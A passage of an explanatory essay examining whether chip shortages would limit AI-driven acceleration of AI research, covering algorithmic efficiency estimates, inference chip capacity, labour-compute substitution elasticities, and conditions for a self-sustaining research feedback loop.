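These differences matter a great deal in a shortage. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a year of progress is equivalent to between nine and ten months of growth in training compute at the recent pace of fourfold a year, compared with three and a half months if they improve 1.5-fold.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in models comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. But the rest also includes gains from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that these gains account for most of what others call algorithmic progress.

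### Gains that need large models

Gundlach's group tried to find the sources of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the remaining ones added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

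The group then compared the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time. They tested both at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. When the group extrapolated to the largest models, the switch to transformers and the other innovations together accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch. A developer limited to small training runs would have gained far less.

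Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in *A* is useless until the developer gets more compute.

They also give a reason to doubt that this pattern would survive a long shortage. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on small models. Progress on GPT-2, a small model, offers some support. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to match its performance 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, well above Gundlach's figure for small models. Hobbyists and researchers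 have competed to train models of that size quickly, so the speedup partly shows what people can achieve when they focus on small models.

### Chips that serve more agents

Hardware can also do more with the same amount of arithmetic, which is easy to mistake for better software. For example, in Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li compared all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The 90% range for growth in agent capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

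Epoch AI used an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. An agent that has been working on a program for hours produces requests like these. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, but also on the size and bandwidth of its memory, the links between chips, and the chip's ability to use numbers stored in fewer bits.

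Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives a gain of about 1.8-fold per unit of arithmetic. None of that gain comes from software, because the index leaves out both the maturity of a chip's software and the efficiency of particular models. Most of it comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the arithmetic. On the index, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, is equal to eight H200s.

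When Epoch AI checked the index with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated output. If every chip fell short by a similar proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged, but if programmers have had less time to adapt their software to the newest chips, usable capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI also expects growth in total agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total should fall towards that rate. Moving from Nvidia's GB300 to its Vera Rubin VR200 should bring a gain of about 2.2-fold per processor, compared with eightfold for the previous upgrade.

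Software savings come on top of these gains. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly, so users forced onto small models by a shortage need not lose capability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. But cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so the decline doesn't show how much the software improved.

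### AI systems that do AI research

Algorithms might improve much faster if AI systems did the research. According to Stewart, Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Even a small fraction of them would greatly outnumber human AI researchers.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. How much a chip shortage slows them depends on how easily labour can replace research compute, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution between the two. Progress could speed up without more chips if careful thought can replace many experiments, but most of the new AI researchers would be waiting for chips if labour and experiments are needed in nearly fixed proportions.

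Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity, σ, is therefore the slope in

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant.

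Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. They assumed that a useful experiment has to grow along with the company's largest models, so they divided research compute by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

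An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 400 times as much research compute per employee. That implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But suppose the company's largest model has also grown 400-fold. Each full-size experiment then costs 40 times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

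The data don't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The high estimate is also fragile, and fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Even 0.89 is far from fixed proportions. At that value, with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 300-fold before compute prevented further gains.

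Easy substitution would still not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find and researchers may duplicate each other's work. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

speed of improvement ∝ *A*^φ × (research effort)^λ,

where *A* is again the quality of the algorithms, φ shows how past progress affects new discoveries, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If these can replace experiments, so that σ is above 1, growth accelerates when φ + λ is above 1. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, for instance, each doubling of *A* would raise its growth rate by about 15%.

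If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and growth keeps accelerating only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

### Why compute might bind late or weakly

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that compute would probably not stop such an acceleration in its early stages. Much of the evidence for a low elasticity comes from other industries, where the ratio of labour to equipment changed only moderately and firms had little time to reorganise. That evidence may be a poor guide to a laboratory that suddenly has thousands of times as many researchers. Even if the elasticity is below 1, the ceiling can be far away, so a great deal of progress could come first.

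He also expects capable AI researchers to use compute better. They could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and write more efficient code. Some ways of improving a model, such as giving it better tools, need few large training runs. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given capability.

Davidson's strongest argument is that algorithms kept improving quickly even while the largest models grew so fast that companies could run few experiments at full size. Researchers must therefore have learned a lot from small ones. The compute needed for one full training run is enough for a thousand experiments that each use a thousandth as much.

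Gundlach's findings are partial evidence against relying on small experiments, because an idea that helps only in large models may look useless in a small test. But his group identified the transformer's growing advantage by running modest experiments at several sizes and extending the trend. If AI systems become better than people at this kind of extrapolation, the number of useful experiments will rise without any new chips. Otherwise, small experiments will still help, but computing power will remain a limit.

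### Weak links in the wider economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about the whole economy. Producing something usually takes many tasks, and the ones nobody has automated limit the gain from automating the others. He points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, even as electricity and then computers transformed many kinds of work.

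Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and AI makes each task it can do 1,000 times more productive. If the same people stay on the remaining tasks, the result follows the same formula as Amdahl's law:

output = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ 1,000),

where *p* is the share of tasks that AI can do.

| Tasks automated | Output, as a multiple of the original |
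|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 91 |
| 100 | 1,000 |

Automating the last of 100 tasks raises output more than automating the other 99. With 90 tasks automated, the gain would be much larger if displaced workers could move to the remaining ten. If they all did, output would rise about 92-fold, but retraining that many people would take years.

Even a tenfold gain would be enormous by historical standards, so Jones's argument is mainly about timing. If Jones is right, the economy could respond slowly to very capable AI until few human tasks remained, and then quite suddenly. AI research could follow the same pattern if some of its tasks still needed people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case by separating AI that becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do from AI that learns to do more of them. The model excludes limits on training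 and experimental compute by design, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues follow progress around a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more useful research, which produces better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This requires

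return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which a result changes when its cause changes by 1%. Multiplying the factors shows whether an improvement is larger or smaller after one pass around the loop.

Several shortages could weaken the loop:

- Human labour could become scarce if AI can carry out experiments but lacks the judgement to choose good ones. In April 2026 Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff and by its model Claude Mythos Preview, and the model's were better 64% of the time. That is a company's test of its own product, but it suggests that this limit is weakening.
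- Experimental compute could limit the benefit of more capable AI, as in Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero.
- A lack of good data could stop better algorithms from producing more capable models. AI systems may be able to create some of the missing data, especially practice problems for reinforcement learning.

AI may also run out of easy improvements. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, further optimisation can at most double the speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, but they could keep making gains for longer. This suggests that progress would speed up and then slow down, at least with the agents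 METR tested.

To estimate roughly what the loop needs to sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so they set the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. In past data, 2.7 times as much training compute raised the index by about 6.5 points, and they assumed that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would do the same. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 6.5-point gain raises research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

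They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported being about four times as productive with AI, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold.

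The 9% figure is probably too high. It is based on engineers' own estimates, which were for Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Research also requires compute, so an increase in engineers' productivity raises research effort by a smaller proportion.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and the other estimates give very different results if everything else stays the same:

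| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If Ho's tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to make the feedback self-sustaining. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It is therefore plausible, but only weakly supported, that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

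The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable models bring in money that pays for more chips, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to cause this alone. That route would be slower and would depend on factories and power plants.

Globaia, a website that summarises such findings, reports that METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The pace could have doubled without self-sustaining feedback, since Anthropic was also buying far more compute.

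### An experiment that would separate the views

The most useful measurement would be how much research progress changes when labour increases and compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

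A doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on labour and compute, the constant-elasticity function gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the labour | With ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Managers could perhaps recognise fixed proportions, but they could hardly tell a 1.3-fold gain from a 1.5-fold one. A tenfold increase in labour would make the cases much easier to tell apart. No company could hire ten times as many researchers for a test, but it could give some teams ten times as much AI labour, which Cunningham and colleagues also suggest as a way to save money. The company would have to count the chips that run the AI workers separately from those that run the experiments, or it would be increasing both inputs at once.

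The teams should also test their ideas on models of several sizes. If improvements found on small models worked equally well on large ones, Davidson's case would be much stronger. If most disappeared at full size, the extra AI researchers would still have to wait for chips.
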